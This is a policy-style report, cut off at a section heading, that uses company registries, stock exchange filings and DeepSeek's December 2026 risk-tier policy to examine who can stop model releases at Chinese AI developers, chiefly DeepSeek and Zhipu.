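# Who can stop a model release at Chinese frontier AI developers: what public records show

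## What does it mean to be able to stop a model release, and what would prove it?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of the leading ones are Chinese, and they often publish their models as open weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on these companies, defines this as letting anyone download, use and modify the parameters that determine how the model responds. A release halt is a decision to delay, refuse or withdraw a model, whether the company meant to publish its weights, sell access to it or put it in a consumer app. The power to halt a release matters most when tests suggest that a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or could escape human control.

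Chinese developers have rarely told the public who can stop a model release, so outsiders infer it from company registries, stock exchange filings, Communist Party disclosures, regulatory filings, signed safety pledges and state media. DeepSeek became a partial exception on 3 December 2026, when it published a policy requiring a new internal committee to approve some releases, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reported. For other developers, ownership of the company, the ability to command it and a duty to stop a dangerous model each need separate evidence. A large shareholder may have no say over products, and a founder with complete command may never have promised to stop a dangerous model.

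### The companies

DeepSeek is the best known of them. Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile that draws on translated Chinese records, dates its founding to July 2023 in Hangzhou. The Business Times' *DeepSeek suspends fundraising after founder’s alleged US-China AI comments go viral* reports that Liang Wenfeng founded the company and that the hedge fund Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management owns it. Its first round of outside funding closed in June 2026 and raised US$7 billion from backers including the internet company Tencent and a state-backed AI investment fund. DeepSeek describes itself as a research team working towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and committed to open source.

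Zhipu is a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University. It offers its GLM models under the brand Z.ai and is listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Qwen is the model family of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group. The Qwen team is part of Alibaba and has no shareholders or board of its own, so the formal power to stop a Qwen release must lie somewhere in Alibaba's chain of command. Two younger developers, MiniMax and Moonshot, serve as comparisons.

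### Four ways to stop a model

A company can halt a model at several points, and different people may hold the switch at each.

The earliest point at which someone can stop a release is training, by refusing a planned model computing time or halting a run partway. Two American developers did this in 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January.

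After training, the company can withhold the weights by keeping the file on its own servers. It may still sell access to the model through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model without holding a copy. Closing the API is a separate step that cuts off every customer at once. Withdrawing a consumer app is another separate step, and in China the company is not the only one that can take it, because a public chatbot needs a filing with the internet regulator and reaches most phones through app stores that other companies run.

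The later options are much less effective for open-weight models. Once the weights are public, people copy them to their own machines and to other hosting sites. The developer can delete its download page, but it cannot recall the copies. 刘 explains that publication weakens a developer's control over downstream use, and that the safety filters running on its servers are not included with the weights. DeepSeek therefore assesses open-weight release separately from its web and API services, and before publishing any model, it tests the model without those filters.

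The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, highlights a warning in the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework that defects in an open base model can also spread to the many systems others build on it.

Government bans on DeepSeek's app show how little a late intervention can do, since they did not remove the model weights that had already been published. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked or banned the app on government devices by early 2025.

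The release of an open-weight model can be fully stopped only before the weights are published. A body that can fine the company, shut down its chatbot or remove its managers afterwards has power over the company, but it can stop a release only if it knows the upload is coming and can act before it happens.

### Authority on paper and in practice

A person or body has formal authority when a law, company charter or written policy gives them the power to decide. They have effective authority when their decisions hold in practice, whether or not any document gives them that power. State authority is the power of public bodies to override a company from outside. These kinds of authority often coincide, but the cases where they differ are more interesting.

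DeepSeek's new committee has formal authority over some open-weight releases, but no public case has tested whether it could hold back a model that the founder wanted to release. 刘 raises the same doubt about the whole industry, because companies wrote these rules for themselves and the hard test comes when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang, appears to have delayed the R2 model in 2025 without any visible rule giving him that power. Rambler's *Выход нейросети DeepSeek R2 отложили из-за недовольства главы компании*, a Russian summary of Reuters reporting, puts the planned release in May 2025 and attributes the delay to Liang's dissatisfaction with the model, not to a vote or a policy. This is decent evidence that Liang could stop a release, but it is second-hand, and his objection concerned quality. The same authority would presumably let him release a model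 he thought was excellent over the objections of his own safety staff.

The standard example of state authority is the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, which Chinese regulators stopped in November 2020, days before trading was due to begin. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy places the suspension among the measures by which the party reasserted its power over technology companies. Ant's decision-makers had chosen to go ahead, but their formal authority did not prevent the suspension. The analogy to model releases is imperfect because a listing requires an exchange and a regulator, whereas a developer can upload a model file by itself in an afternoon.

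### The offices of a Chinese company

Registries and filings record who holds which office. China's Company Law, whose current version took effect in July 2024, sets the powers of each office.

The shareholders' meeting is the company's highest body. It elects and removes directors, amends the company's charter (its articles of association) and approves changes in capital, but it does not ordinarily run products. The board of directors sets business plans and appoints the general manager, who runs daily operations and answers to the board. A small company, or one with few shareholders, may replace the board with a sole director who exercises the board's powers.

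Two further terms, "legal representative" and "actual controller", cause most of the confusion. The legal representative is the one person whom the registry lists as able to bind the company by signature. This person must by law be a director or manager who handles the company's affairs, but need not be the founder or have much influence over research. The actual controller is whoever can direct the company's conduct through investments, agreements or other arrangements, and may hold no office in the company.

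None of these provisions mentions AI models. By default, a release looks like ordinary business, so the general manager would decide it unless the board or the charter reserves that decision. Suppose the actual controller objects the day before a planned release. Formally, the controller may have to use shareholder votes to replace the directors, who would then replace the manager. In practice, a manager who can foresee this will probably cancel the release after one phone call. Control of a company is therefore some evidence of the power to stop a release, but this is an inference about how people behave under threat of dismissal. Company law gives none of these office-holders a specific duty to stop a model on safety grounds.

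### What would count as proof

Public evidence on this question varies a great deal in strength. From strongest to weakest, it falls into roughly this order:

1. A recorded halt with a named decider. Someone stopped a particular model, and the record identifies who and why. The OpenAI and Anthropic pauses come close, although in the account above the decider is simply "the company". The R2 delay has a named person but the wrong reason.
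2. A written rule that names who decides. It establishes formal authority, and leaves open whether anyone has ever used it.
3. A general duty on the company. In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments that include red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find severe threats), as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes. A promise of this kind binds the company as a whole and leaves open who inside it must act.
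4. Ownership or presence. A shareholding, a seat on the board, a party branch or a state fund among the investors shows that someone has a possible channel of influence. It does not show that the channel carries decisions about models.

A developer has to test a model before it can halt a release on safety grounds, but it can also test a model and release it anyway. In September 2025, a person familiar with the matter told the *South China Morning Post* that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for "frontier risks", the severe dangers that come with the most capable systems. The article, *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025), added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce such results. If a Chinese developer had quietly shelved a model after a bad result, outsiders would probably never have heard of it, so the lack of a recorded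 halt is only weak evidence that no one could order one.

A legal requirement can also move a company from a general duty towards a written rule. A Chinese draft regulation, translated by CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, would require organisations developing AI to set up an ethics review committee or outsource the work. The government issued a final trial version in April 2026. DeepSeek calls its new body the AI Technology Ethics Committee. The timing and the name's similarity to the regulation's title suggest that DeepSeek created the committee at least partly to comply, but this is a guess.

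### What a direct answer would look like

Developers outside China have begun to answer this question in frontier safety frameworks, their published policies for identifying and managing severe risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 developers, none of them Chinese, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A few of those criteria specify what the missing Chinese records would need to show.

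One criterion covers risk owners, meaning identified people who answer for particular risks. Microsoft scored highest, at 75%, for delegating risk decisions to designated senior executives. Another criterion covers management-level risk committees, where the median score was zero and the exception was G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, with 90%. G42's governance board consists of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel, so an outsider knows which four office-holders to ask about a release. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on go/no-go rules, which cover who decides whether a model proceeds and on what basis. The companies did worse on having a binding policy to pause development when safeguards fall short, where none scored above 50%.

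OpenAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, shows how much a written policy can make clear. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. The safety group has no veto, but a reader can tell who advises, who decides and who can overturn the decision. Across the twelve companies in the study, Stelling and colleagues found that final decision and veto rights were generally unclear, and they caution that documents may not match practice. Nearly all developers do badly on this, and Chinese developers do worse.

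DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 is the first Chinese document here that one can hold against these criteria. It sorts unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with existing ones:

| Tier | Capability in a given risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest current open-weight models | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight models, below the global frontier | Analysis against risk "red lines", strict mitigations, committee approval |
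| L3 | At or above the global frontier | As for L2, plus an internally recorded safety margin between remaining risk and the red line |

The committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global reports that members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that outside experts can be invited. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

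This is a real go/no-go rule with a named body, and it would earn credit on the criterion for a management committee. It falls short of G42's answer because it identifies departments, while G42 identifies office-holders. DeepSeek published only a summary, and the press accounts of it leave out who chairs the committee, how it votes, whether Liang can overrule it and who assigns a model's tier. The last omission may matter most, because a model classed as L1 never needs the committee's approval. The accounts also differ slightly on scope. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists explicit approval as a condition for releasing any L2 model, while Yicai Global and 刘 tie the committee's approval to open weights. It is therefore uncertain who would stop an L2 model that DeepSeek planned to offer only through its app or API.

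Another weakness of the tiers is that their boundaries move with the competition. Each time any company publishes a stronger open-weight model, the L1 category expands, so a model that would have needed approval in the spring may not need it in the autumn. Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions in several Western frameworks and warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards slip collectively.

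## What do company registries show about who controls DeepSeek?

DeepSeek's December policy leaves open whether Liang Wenfeng can overrule the committee that approves releases. Company records show who could replace the managers on that committee, but not whether Liang can overrule it. According to the latest filings, he controls more than 99% of DeepSeek's shares. Outside investors control almost none, although they have reportedly put in well over 100 billion yuan.

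### What the registry records

China's market regulator runs a public website for looking up companies, the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System. An entry gives the company's legal name, address, permitted lines of business, registered capital, shareholders, legal representative, directors, managers and supervisors, along with a log of changes. Entries for partnerships list the partners and the managing partner who runs the business. DeepSeek is listed under its operating company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Company.

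Registered capital is the sum that shareholders have formally subscribed. Shareholders in a Chinese limited liability company vote in proportion to their subscribed capital, unless the articles of association provide otherwise. Registered capital is usually much smaller than what investors pay, because the rest of their money goes into the company's reserves. DeepSeek's was about 19.9 million yuan in November 2026, when the press reported a valuation of more than 600 billion yuan.

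Most press reports on DeepSeek's ownership cite Tianyancha or Qichacha, two commercial services that republish registry data. The republished data is as reliable as the registry. The services also add their own calculations, such as a person's final share across every chain of ownership, and these can be out of date, as one for DeepSeek was in April 2026.

The registry logs that a company has filed new articles of association but doesn't publish them, and their text and any shareholder agreements usually stay private. DeepSeek filed new articles on 24 November 2026, the same day it registered a change of investors and widened its business scope to include telecoms services, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026). Those articles could give one shareholder extra votes or require a board decision before DeepSeek publishes any weights, but the log entry doesn't show whether they do.

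### Liang's stake, filing by filing

For DeepSeek's first three years, its register showed Liang holding 1% directly and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en holding 99%. Exovera found that Liang owned 50.1% of Cheng'en in January 2025, and that nearly all the rest belonged to a second partnership, which he shared with colleagues from the hedge fund High-Flyer and others. No High-Flyer company was a direct shareholder in DeepSeek, although press accounts often describe High-Flyer as its owner. High-Flyer was connected to DeepSeek through Liang, his colleagues and the fund's money.

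In April 2026 DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Liu reported from Tianyancha data, in *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*, that Liang supplied the whole increase. His contribution rose from 100,000 to 5.1 million yuan, and his direct stake from 1% to 34%. Cheng'en's contribution stayed at 9.9 million yuan, so its share fell to 66%.

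The most authoritative ownership figures come from the stock market listing of the robot maker Unitree, which went public in Shanghai in August 2026 and reserved some shares for strategic investors, including DeepSeek. 宋 (2026), in *梁文锋，为什么投王兴兴？*, traces the figures to the verification report on those investors that underwriters prepare for the exchange. 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售* (2026) attributes them to a statement DeepSeek supplied. Liang held 31.0078% directly and controlled another 68.7129% through two partnerships, Cheng'en and the newer Hangzhou Chengli, for a total of 99.7207%. The statement identifies him as the actual controller. This is better evidence than a data vendor's estimate because a company has good reason to be careful in another company's offering papers.

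Unitree's official results notice, printed in 中国证券报 (2026), confirms that DeepSeek bought 933,399 shares for about 140.8 million yuan and agreed to hold them for 36 months. The purchase was 2.31% of the shares on offer but, as 宋 explains, only about 0.23% of Unitree. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* (2026) later reported a two percent stake in Unitree, which is roughly ten times too high and may come from mistaking DeepSeek's share of the offering for its share of the company.

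DeepSeek's registered capital rose again in November, from 16.447496 million to 19.918707 million yuan, according to state registry records cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). A new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, joined the register with a 17.265% stake, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億*.

| | January 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
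| Registered capital (million yuan) | 10 | 15 | 16.45 | 19.92 |
| Liang, directly | 1% | 34% | 31.0% | 25.6%* |
| Ningbo Cheng'en (Liang and colleagues) | 99% | 66% | 60.2%* | 49.7%* |
| Hangzhou Chengli (June investors) | – | – | 8.5%* | 7.0%* |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (November investors) | – | – | – | 17.3% |
| Everyone else | – | – | 0.28% | 0.4%* |
| **Total under Liang's control** | 100%* | 100% | 99.7% | 99.6%* |
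| **Liang's look-through interest** | 84.3% | 89.5%* | 81.65% | 67.4% |

The starred figures are calculations that assume Liang's 5.1 million yuan and Cheng'en's 9.9 million have not changed since April, and that Chengli kept its holding in November. DeepSeek's own August figure supports the first assumption, because 5.1 million divided by 16.447496 million is 31.0078%, which matches it to the fourth decimal place. The November column may be slightly out of date, because DeepSeek registered the further change of investors a week later.

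### How one person votes a whole partnership

A partnership that owns shares in DeepSeek counts as one shareholder, however many partners it has. Under Chinese partnership law, the general partner runs a limited partnership, while the limited partners supply money and cannot act on its behalf. The general partner therefore votes all of the partnership's shares in DeepSeek.

For example, the managing partner of Chengyan, the November vehicle, is a small company called Hangzhou Chengce. Liang owns 99% of Chengce, and Tao Sha owns the other 1%. Liang decides how Chengce votes Chengyan's entire 17.265% stake in DeepSeek. Tencent supplied 9.5653% of Chengyan's capital through a subsidiary, according to IT之家. This gives Tencent an economic interest of about 1.65% in DeepSeek through Chengyan (9.5653% of 17.265%), but no vote.

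Liang can control the partnership with hardly any money in it. 世界新聞網 reports that he withdrew as a direct partner in Chengyan when the investors came in but kept control through Chengce. Chengce also manages Chengli.

The partnership agreements are private, so public records don't show whether the limited partners can remove the managing partner or must consent to certain votes. Even if Liang lost control of both investor partnerships, his direct stake and Cheng'en would still give him about 75% of the votes.

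### Why his economic stake is smaller

*Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, a company that traces Chinese ownership data, put Liang's look-through interest in DeepSeek at 81.6% on 6 August 2026. A look-through interest measures how much of a company's value belongs to someone, regardless of who votes the shares. DeepSeek said he controlled 99.7% of its shares that month.

Both numbers are right, and it is possible to reconstruct the gap. Liang's share of Cheng'en, counting his indirect holdings, was about 84.1%. His look-through interest in August was therefore:

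31.0% + (84.1% × 60.2%) ≈ 81.65%

The missing 18 percentage points belong to other people whose shares Liang votes. His partners in Cheng'en hold about 9.5 points and the investors in Chengli about 8.5. The same calculation for November gives him an economic stake of 67.4%, which matches the figure that The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) took from registry filings. The article concludes that Liang "still controls more than two-thirds of DeepSeek", which greatly understates his control because the figure measures his economic stake rather than his votes.

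The vendors' April figure for Liang's beneficial share is wrong. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％* reported that he had a beneficial share of 84.29% and 100% of the votes after the capital increase, and Liu reported a share of 84.3%. But 84.29% already appears in Exovera's tables from January 2025, when Liang held only 1% directly. His beneficial share must have risen when he bought another 33%, to about 89.5% by the formula above. The data service had probably not rerun its calculation.

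Look-through calculations can also assign stakes to the wrong people. WireScreen attributes 1.7% and 1.0% of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and Xu Chenye, two of Tencent's founders, and treats these stakes as personal exposure. Their total is close to the roughly 2.8% that Tencent's reported investment in June would have bought. The calculation may have traced a Tencent vehicle back to founders who hold it in name only. WireScreen does caution that nominee arrangements can separate ownership from control.

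The method is more useful for finding investment that the direct register does not show. Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen traced the funds back to their own investors and found eighteen government bodies with a combined 18.1%. This gives the state a financial interest in Moonshot's success, but it is poor evidence of state control over Moonshot's models, since an investor several layers removed does not vote in the company itself.

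### What a blocking stake can block

Liang's move to 34% in April attracted attention because it put the stake in his own name above one-third, enough to block certain shareholder decisions. Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* explains that these decisions, known as special resolutions, need two-thirds of the votes under China's Company Law. With Liang at 34%, the other shareholders together had 66%, just short of the 66.67% they would need.

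Special resolutions cover changes to the articles, capital increases or reductions, mergers, divisions, dissolution and changes in the company's legal form. This list does not include releasing a model. Other shareholder decisions, including electing directors, ordinarily need a simple majority.

So a blocking stake is not evidence that its holder can block releases. If Liang had only his 34% and the other shareholders wanted to publish a model he considered dangerous, he could block a merger but could not stop them from electing a director who would publish the model. The exception would be if DeepSeek's articles required a two-thirds vote to release a model, but the articles are not public.

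Liang also soon lost his personal blocking stake, as new shares diluted it to below one-third by August and about a quarter by November. This did not reduce his control in practice, because he also votes the partnerships' shares. His total is far above the two-thirds needed to pass special resolutions by himself. He could therefore add a binding veto for DeepSeek's safety committee to the articles, and later remove it, without anyone else's agreement.

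The outside investors could not stop Liang even if they had ordinary votes. Chengli and Chengyan together hold about 24.3% of DeepSeek, and small direct holdings bring the total to 24.7%, well below one-third. Liang does not yet need the protection of the non-voting structure, but it could become important if DeepSeek keeps selling new shares.

### What the investors got for their money

Investors in DeepSeek's June 2026 round had to put their money into a limited partnership managed by Liang, could not sell for five years and received no voting rights, according to a Reuters summary of a report in The Information, carried by The Standard. The only exception was the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly in DeepSeek, received voting rights and avoided the lock-up. Reuters could not immediately verify any of these details.

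Filings have since confirmed the structure, with Chengli on the register and Liang's company managing it. Liang controls all but 0.2793% of the shares, according to DeepSeek's August statement. That remainder is consistent with the 0.28% that WireScreen attributes to the national fund. Press reports are still the source for the lock-up and for two rights that 金融界 says the commercial investors received: priority access to financial information and first refusal in later rounds.

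The filings can also be used to check the leaked amounts. 金融界 lists contributions totaling 30 billion yuan from the commercial investors, led by Tencent with about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL with about 5 billion. If that bought Chengli's 8.5%, the whole company was worth about 352 billion yuan. The national fund reportedly paid 980 million for its 0.2793%, which implies a value of 351 billion. These two valuations come from separate leaks and differ by less than one percent, so the leaked amounts are probably accurate.

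Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*, reported that Liang put in around 20 billion yuan, more than anyone else, and that leading the round would ensure he still steered the company. Yet his registered contribution was 5.1 million yuan before and after the round, so the money apparently bought him no new shares in June. It may have paid for the shares he took in April, or gone into the company's reserves. Either way, he already had all the votes before any outsider invested, and he kept them by putting the outsiders into a partnership.

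The national fund holds the only outside vote, but its 0.28% is too small to pass or block anything, with one possible exception. If Liang lost control of Cheng'en, his direct stake and the two investor partnerships would leave him with 49.9% of the votes, and the small direct shareholders could decide an ordinary resolution. This is unlikely because he owns most of Cheng'en. The fund may have private contractual rights, as the holder of a special management share does, but its registered stake is not evidence of them.

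The second round, registered in November, followed the same pattern on a larger scale. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* put the total at about 100 billion yuan, citing unnamed sources. Later reports put it at 105.5 billion, and 聯合新聞網's *AI造富 DeepSeek梁文鋒身價1.8兆元* notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed its figures. The registry does show that Chengyan gained 31 partners, including investment arms of the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom.

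世界新聞網 reports that state capital supplied more than a fifth of the money, although some state investors did not invest because they were unwilling to join the partnership structure. It also reports that demand exceeded the shares on offer, and that investors had almost no room to negotiate terms and received limited information about the company. If that is accurate, DeepSeek's investors have little power to stop a release. They cannot vote, they might not hear of a dangerous test result, and threatening to withhold money would have little effect because other investors are waiting.

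Chengyan took almost all of the new shares, but about 32,000 yuan of the new registered capital, or 0.16% of DeepSeek, must have gone to somebody else. The press accounts do not identify the buyer, but the national fund is the obvious candidate because it already invests directly.

### The registered officers

Liang's votes let him choose DeepSeek's managers, but the most recent detailed record does not list him as one. That record, Exovera's January 2025 profile, lists Pei Tian as legal representative, general manager and executive director, the title for a sole director. Press reports call Liang the chief executive, but the record shows him in no corresponding office.

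Taken literally, this means that Pei had formal authority over releases in January 2025, both as manager and as the director to whom the manager answered. In practice, Pei probably could not have held back a model that Liang wanted to publish. Exovera reports that all of DeepSeek's researchers answered directly to Liang, who could have replaced Pei with a single shareholder vote. Pei's signature may well have been necessary for some contracts, but that does not show that Pei could block a release.

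Pei may still hold these posts. The press followed DeepSeek's 2026 filings closely and reported changes to its capital, shareholders, business scope and articles of association, but no new legal representative. If Liang had taken over the position, the press would probably have reported it. This inference rests only on the absence of such reports, and a current registry extract could overturn it.

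The other registered officer was Wang Miaojun, the supervisor. In Chinese companies, a supervisor inspects the accounts and can challenge directors who break the law or the company's articles of association. Wang also headed compliance and risk control at one of High-Flyer's investment firms, after a career in securities and trust companies. The supervisor is the closest thing to an internal check that the register shows, but the role concerns financial and legal compliance and gives its holder no say over models.

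It is also not entirely clear which company's officers could stop a release. Exovera's profile lists 139 research and development staff, but its registry data show only four people enrolled in social insurance at the Hangzhou company. Other DeepSeek entities presumably employed most of the staff. Pei held the same three posts at a Beijing affiliate and so may have had the same formal authority there, but the person who uploads a model could work for a company with a separate registry record.

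A listing prospectus would answer several of these questions, because it would have to identify DeepSeek's directors and senior managers and describe its voting arrangements. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) relays a Reuters report that DeepSeek has hired the securities firm to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, a Shanghai board for technology companies. The securities firm normally coaches a company on listing rules before the company applies. In late November, The Straits Times still described the offering as a possibility for 2027, and no DeepSeek prospectus had appeared. Until one does, even senior appointments become public through leaks. 联合早报's *DeepSeek据报聘高瓴创投合伙人严文韬任首席财务官* (2026) relied on unnamed sources to report that DeepSeek had hired Yan Wentao, a venture capital partner, as its finance chief.

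Even if every entry were current, the registry would not fill the remaining gap, because it has no field for a safety office, the steps a model must pass before release, or a veto the founder has given to someone else. DeepSeek's ethics committee exists under an internal policy, which the company does not have to register. If Liang gave one of his engineers the final say over open-weight releases, or later took it back, DeepSeek's entry would not change.

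## What do stock exchange filings add about Zhipu and Alibaba?

Zhipu and Alibaba have sold shares to the public, so they must tell investors far more than DeepSeek has to tell the company registry. Their filings show who runs each company, which shareholders have agreed to vote together and who can choose its directors. Readers can use this information to work out who could replace the managers who release models. The filings are less useful for finding out whether anyone can veto a release on safety grounds, because no listing rule requires companies to disclose this.

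### What a listed company has to disclose

A company publishes a prospectus when it first offers its shares to the public. Zhipu and Alibaba are both listed in Hong Kong, where a prospectus must explain how the main shareholders are connected, summarise any agreement that gives them control, describe the directors and senior managers, and set out the risks to the business. If two shareholders have signed a contract to vote together, the prospectus has to report it, whereas a registry entry would just list them separately.

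After listing, the company publishes an annual report with a section on corporate governance. Hong Kong requires an audit committee, which oversees the accounts and internal controls, and committees for executive pay and director nominations. It also requires a yearly environmental, social and governance (ESG) report, in which the board explains how it oversees those subjects. The rules don't require a committee for AI safety, though a company may add one.

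Hong Kong's rules also hold every director to duties of honesty, care and diligence. A director who learned that a model could cause a disaster would have good reason to object, since lawsuits and sanctions could ruin the company. But directors owe these duties to the company, not to the public. If the model mostly endangered outsiders and the company was unlikely to face lawsuits or sanctions, a director who stayed quiet would not clearly be in breach.

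A listed company must promptly announce inside information, meaning facts that would significantly move its share price, with exceptions for some confidential matters such as trade secrets. This is the disclosure duty most likely to reveal a halted release. If Zhipu shelved a flagship model that investors were expecting, it might have to tell them, while DeepSeek, as a private company, would not have to. Zhipu would probably announce the delay without saying who ordered it.

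The summary of Zhipu's prospectus lists the company's major risks, including the loss of researchers, reliance on other companies' computing power and new regulation. All of them concern harm to Zhipu's business, and none describes a model that Zhipu might have to hold back. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu and nine subsidiaries on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The prospectus does describe the export control measures that Zhipu adopted across the whole group in response. Investors needed to know about these measures because an export control violation could cost them money.

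Zhipu also told investors that none of its models had required regulatory approval. Its chatbot was one of the first in China to complete a regulatory filing, so the company does not consider a filing to be an approval.

### Zhipu's founders vote as a group

When Zhipu listed on 8 January 2026, eight shareholders who had agreed to act in concert held 30.2% of the company, according to WireScreen, which cites the prospectus. Five of them are founders: Liu Debing, Tang Jie, Li Juanzi, Zhang Peng and a Dr Xu. The other three are partnerships. Huihui and Zhideng hold shares for employees, and Liu ran Beijing Lianpai as general partner when Zhipu was founded.

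| Members of the group | Share of Zhipu at listing |
|---|---|
| Huihui and Zhideng (employee shares) | 15.1% |
| Beijing Lianpai | 7.7% |
| Tang Jie | 6.1% |
| Liu, Li, Zhang and Xu in their own names | 1.3%* |
| **Total** | **30.2%** |

The individual figures come from *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, a page on the investor data site Simply Wall St. The page shows the employee shares as a single scheme. The starred figure is the remainder of the 30.2%. It is consistent with the small personal stakes that Simply Wall St lists elsewhere (0.76% for Li, 0.21% for Liu and 0.09% for Zhang), which leave about 0.2% for Xu, who started with the same stake as Liu.

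Liu appears to control most of this block. etnet, a Hong Kong financial data service, reported his stake as 20.82% on the day Zhipu went public, which evidently includes shares he controls through partnerships. His own shares account for 0.2 percentage points and Beijing Lianpai for 7.7. The other 12.9 most likely belong to the larger of the two employee partnerships. If so, Liu directs more than two-thirds of the group's votes, many of them from shares whose value belongs to Zhipu's staff.

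Zhipu's prospectus calls the eight its "controlling shareholders", a label Hong Kong applies to holders of at least 30% of the votes. They were barely above that threshold, and a later share sale could take them below it. UDN's *智譜上市半年迎首批限售股解禁 擬募314億港元加碼AI布局* (2026) reported in July that Zhipu would sell up to 19.78 million new shares, equal to 4.25% of the enlarged company, for about HK$31.4 billion. The group held about 133 million shares at listing. If its members have not bought or sold any since, selling all the new shares would leave them with about 28.6%.

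A block of that size can more easily stop a shareholder resolution than pass one. Zhipu is a joint-stock company, so under Chinese law only the votes of shareholders who take part in a meeting count. A special resolution needs two-thirds of those votes, so the founders could block one on their own if turnout were below about 86%. To elect a director alone, they would need turnout below about 57%. The 25 largest holders listed by Simply Wall St owned 75.8% of Zhipu, so the founders could not count on turnout below 57% if a serious dispute brought the big investors to the meeting.

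This is a much weaker position than Liang Wenfeng's at DeepSeek, where no combination of outsiders could outvote him. Zhipu's outside shareholders could in principle combine to replace the board, and the new board could replace the chief executive. That would take months and require a shared grievance, so it is a poor way to stop a particular model. Still, Zhipu's managers have to consider that shareholders might object to a release or to a costly delay.

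### What an acting-in-concert agreement binds

An acting-in-concert agreement is a contract in which shareholders promise to vote the same way. These promises can be broad. *Our Single Largest Group of Shareholders*, a chapter from another Hong Kong company's listing documents, describes a 2021 agreement by the company's founders to act together at board and shareholder meetings on business operations, corporate governance and major issues. A different company's chapter of the same title describes an agreement by two founders to consult each other and reach a unanimous position before any board or shareholder resolution. That agreement ran for a fixed term, and the founders had already replaced it once when it expired.

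Both agreements apply only to votes. A model release that the chief executive approves as routine business never comes to a vote, so neither agreement would cover it. Zhipu's founders might still consult each other about important models, as co-founders usually do, but the agreement would not require them to.

If the founders disagreed about a dangerous model and the matter reached a meeting, the outcome would depend heavily on the group's rule for settling disputes. Under a unanimity rule, any founder could prevent the group from taking a position. If the majority of the group's shares prevailed, Liu would probably decide alone. Some agreements require everyone to follow one founder. The 30.2% figure is the same under all of these rules, so readers can't tell from it which founder would win.

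Founders who are also directors have a director's duty to act in the interests of the whole company, and a private promise to vote with other shareholders doesn't remove that duty. A founder on Zhipu's board who believed that a release would badly damage the company would have legal grounds to vote against it, even if the other shareholders in the agreement supported it.

### The state and university stakes

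Government bodies held 4.9% of Zhipu at listing and Tsinghua University held another 3.5%, according to WireScreen's report on the prospectus. Together they held 8.4%, or roughly 7.9% after the July share sale, which is many times the national fund's 0.28% of DeepSeek. These shares carry ordinary votes, which could matter in a close contest because the founders lack a majority. The votes can't pass or block anything on their own, and several government bodies would have to vote the same way for even the 4.9% to count as one block.

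When Zhipu was founded in 2019, a technology transfer company linked to Tsinghua held about 12% of it. New investors have since diluted that stake. Tsinghua may have more influence through its staff than through its shares. Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026) describes Tang Jie, who led the founding team, as a professor in Tsinghua's computer science department. A university can put pressure on its professors whether or not it owns shares, but no filing shows Tsinghua doing so over a model.

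### Chairman, chief executive and chief scientist

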